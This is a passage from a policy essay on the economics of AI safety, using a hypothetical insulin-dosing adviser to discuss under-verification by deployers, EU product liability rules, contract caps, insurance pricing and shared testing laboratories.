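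Three of the model's assumptions don't hold for the insulin adviser. The model treats safety as one number, so the developer's work and the deployer's are interchangeable, but no amount of testing by the developer can fix a deployer's form that has no question about recent injections. It assumes that a deployer can only add safety, whereas fine-tuning can remove it. It also assumes that the regulator can measure safety and enforce the minimum perfectly, which nobody can yet do for a language model.

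The fixed revenue share also matters, because in the full model the companies bargain over the share after they learn the rules. With the 0.8 minimum, a developer that received less than 40% of the revenue would do better by contributing, so a deployer with enough bargaining power could prevent the fall in safety. With a minimum of 0.95, the deployer would have to push the developer's share below 10%, which few developers would accept.

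A large developer also sells to thousands of businesses outside medicine, so one regulator's tighter rules for device makers probably wouldn't lead it to neglect its model's safety. It might, however, drop work that only device makers need, such as testing doses. The FDA's proposals would likewise put firm duties on the device maker, while the developer's file would be voluntary.

### Why deployers verify too little

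In Laufer and colleagues' model, customers pay for safety, but in practice they often can't see it. If that cut the revenue per unit of safety in the example from 2 to 0.2, the level of safety without rules would fall from 1.0 to 0.1.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow. They argue that the cost of having AI do a task is falling fast, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and falls slowly, if at all. The first products to spread widely, such as chat and images, had output that people can check in seconds. As AI takes on longer and riskier tasks, more of its work falls into the "Runaway Risk Zone", where tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Companies still have reason to use AI for such work, because they keep the gains while other people bear part of the risk.

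In the insulin adviser example, a dose recommendation from the model costs about 1.2 cents, at the price used earlier for a short answer. Five minutes of a clinician's time costs nearly $17, about 1,400 times as much.

The earlier cost comparison can show how much testing is lost. There, each unit of testing cost c, and n units left a failure rate of a/n. A deployer that bears only a share s of the harm keeps its own costs lowest by doing

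n = √(sNLa/c)

units of testing. If it bears a quarter of the harm, because patients bear the rest, it does half as much testing as it would if it bore all of it, and the failure rate doubles.

The shortfall is worse when others benefit from the test. Suppose 100 hospitals use the same product, share all their results, and each bear a quarter of the harm to their own patients. Each hospital stops testing once the shared total reaches the amount it would have done alone, so the 100 hospitals together do no more testing than one would. Minimising costs for everyone, patients included, would take 20 times as much. This assumes that every test is equally useful to every hospital, which exaggerates the effect, but hospitals do have an incentive to wait for someone else's results.

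Catalini and colleagues therefore want governments to treat the tools and data for verification as public goods, and to make companies liable for the harm they now pass on. They also expect a shortage of people who can check AI's work. Experts learn by doing routine work as juniors, and if AI does that work, fewer people will become experts. Hospitals that let an AI adviser set every dose may eventually struggle to find clinicians who can tell when it is wrong.

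The argument is theoretical and applies best where only a person can judge the output. A program can check a dose against the doctor's maximum with almost no effort, so confining a model also makes it easier to verify.

### Liability

Liability makes a company bear more of the harm its products cause. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless, and it explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product. An app's maker and the company behind its model could both be liable. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date.

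| Company | When it is liable | A defence it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Product maker | The product was defective and injured someone | The defect probably didn't exist when the product left its control |
| Developer | Its model was a defective component and made the product defective | The defect came from the product's design or the product maker's instructions |
| Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service | As the manufacturer of the modified product | The defect lies in a part that the modification didn't affect |

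The patient can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If the patient presents a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective, which gives companies a reason to keep good test records. The maker also remains responsible for defects that its later updates introduce.

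These rules roughly follow the division of work between companies. If the adviser never asked about recent injections, the developer would argue that the product's design was at fault. If the model miscalculated from complete information, the product maker could make a claim against the developer. A company whose fine-tuning counted as a substantial modification would struggle to use the last defence, because the weights it changed affect every answer. The maker of the film recommender faces little liability, since a poor recommendation injures nobody. Liability therefore gives companies the most incentive to verify critical uses, and nobody has to list those uses in advance.

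Liability still works imperfectly. A patient who has a seizure at night may never connect it with the app's advice, and many who do will not sue. If only one injured patient in ten recovers the full loss, the company bears a tenth of the harm and does about a third of the testing it would do if it bore all of it. A small product maker can also go bankrupt before it pays. A hospital that only uses the adviser is not its manufacturer, so the hospital's liability falls under ordinary national negligence law.

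### Contracts and insurance

Under the directive, a contract can't reduce what a company owes an injured patient. Contracts between companies can still decide which of them pays, within the limits of national law. In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic generally capped the developer's liability at about what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. At 1.2 cents an answer and 1,000 answers a day, the adviser's maker would pay about $4,400 a year, so the developer's liability would be capped at about that amount, while a single harmful dose in the earlier example cost $100,000. Such a cap leaves the developer with almost no financial reason to test doses for this customer.

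Larger customers can negotiate better terms, and developers accept some risks. Both companies promised to defend business customers against certain copyright claims, probably because many refused to buy without that promise. Makers of medical products might win a similar promise about undisclosed model changes if they asked together.

Insurers could make verification save money by charging less to cover a well-tested adviser, which would reward testing even if patients couldn't see it. US fire insurers backed the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 because they wanted someone to test electrical products. The market for AI cover is much less mature. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling cover, with underwriters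 at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by an AI product performing worse than expected.

Insurance against AI failures is hard to price when many products run on the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 product makers, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim in any year. It should expect about $10 million in claims a year. If the failures are independent, claims will exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If the products all run on one model and fail together, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. An insurer facing that risk will limit its cover, charge much more, or ask for evidence about the model, which only the developer can supply.

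### Shared testing bodies

A shared laboratory could test a product once for many hospitals, much as a developer can test a model once for many products. It could also pool cases from small hospitals that have too few patients to test the product on their own. Fifty hospitals with 20 sepsis cases each would have 1,000 in total, enough to rule out a miss rate above 0.3% if the tool misses none.

Pooling can hide a local failure, though. If the tool misses 30% of cases at one of the 50 hospitals and none elsewhere, the pooled miss rate is only 0.6%. If a laboratory reported each hospital's results separately, the 6 misses in 20 cases at that hospital would be hard to overlook. But 20 cases would be too few to detect a small local problem.

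Some decisions also have to be made locally. According to RAPS, Peter Elkin, who chairs biomedical informatics at the University at Buffalo, told the FDA's advisers that local governance probably matters more than national governance because values are often local. A clinic two hours from the nearest emergency department may want an AI adviser to send patients in earlier than a city hospital would. A laboratory can measure how often the AI adviser sends patients in, but each hospital or clinic has to decide whether that is too often.

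A testing laboratory is harder to trust when product makers choose and pay it, because lenient laboratories then attract business. The EU's system for medical devices already relies on private certifiers that manufacturers pay, and it has failed badly at least once. TÜV Rheinland had certified the quality system of PIP, a French company that was filling breast implants with industrial silicone. In 2024, the Coalition for Health AI proposed a network of assurance laboratories for the US. Critics objected that the large technology companies and health systems among the coalition's members might judge their own products or their competitors'.

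If hospitals pay voluntarily, each can wait for the others to do so. The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, similarly argues that a public-private scheme to monitor devices after sale will succeed only if manufacturers and providers have enough reason to contribute, and that few will adopt it if it burdens staff. A levy on every sale, with the regulator choosing the laboratory and publishing the results, would deal with both problems. The levy would raise each product's price, but by less than if every hospital repeated the same test.

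EPRI, the research institute behind the alarm assistant, already gets much of its funding from electricity companies and could test such tools for small members that have no AI staff. A different organization would need to test EPRI's own assistant.
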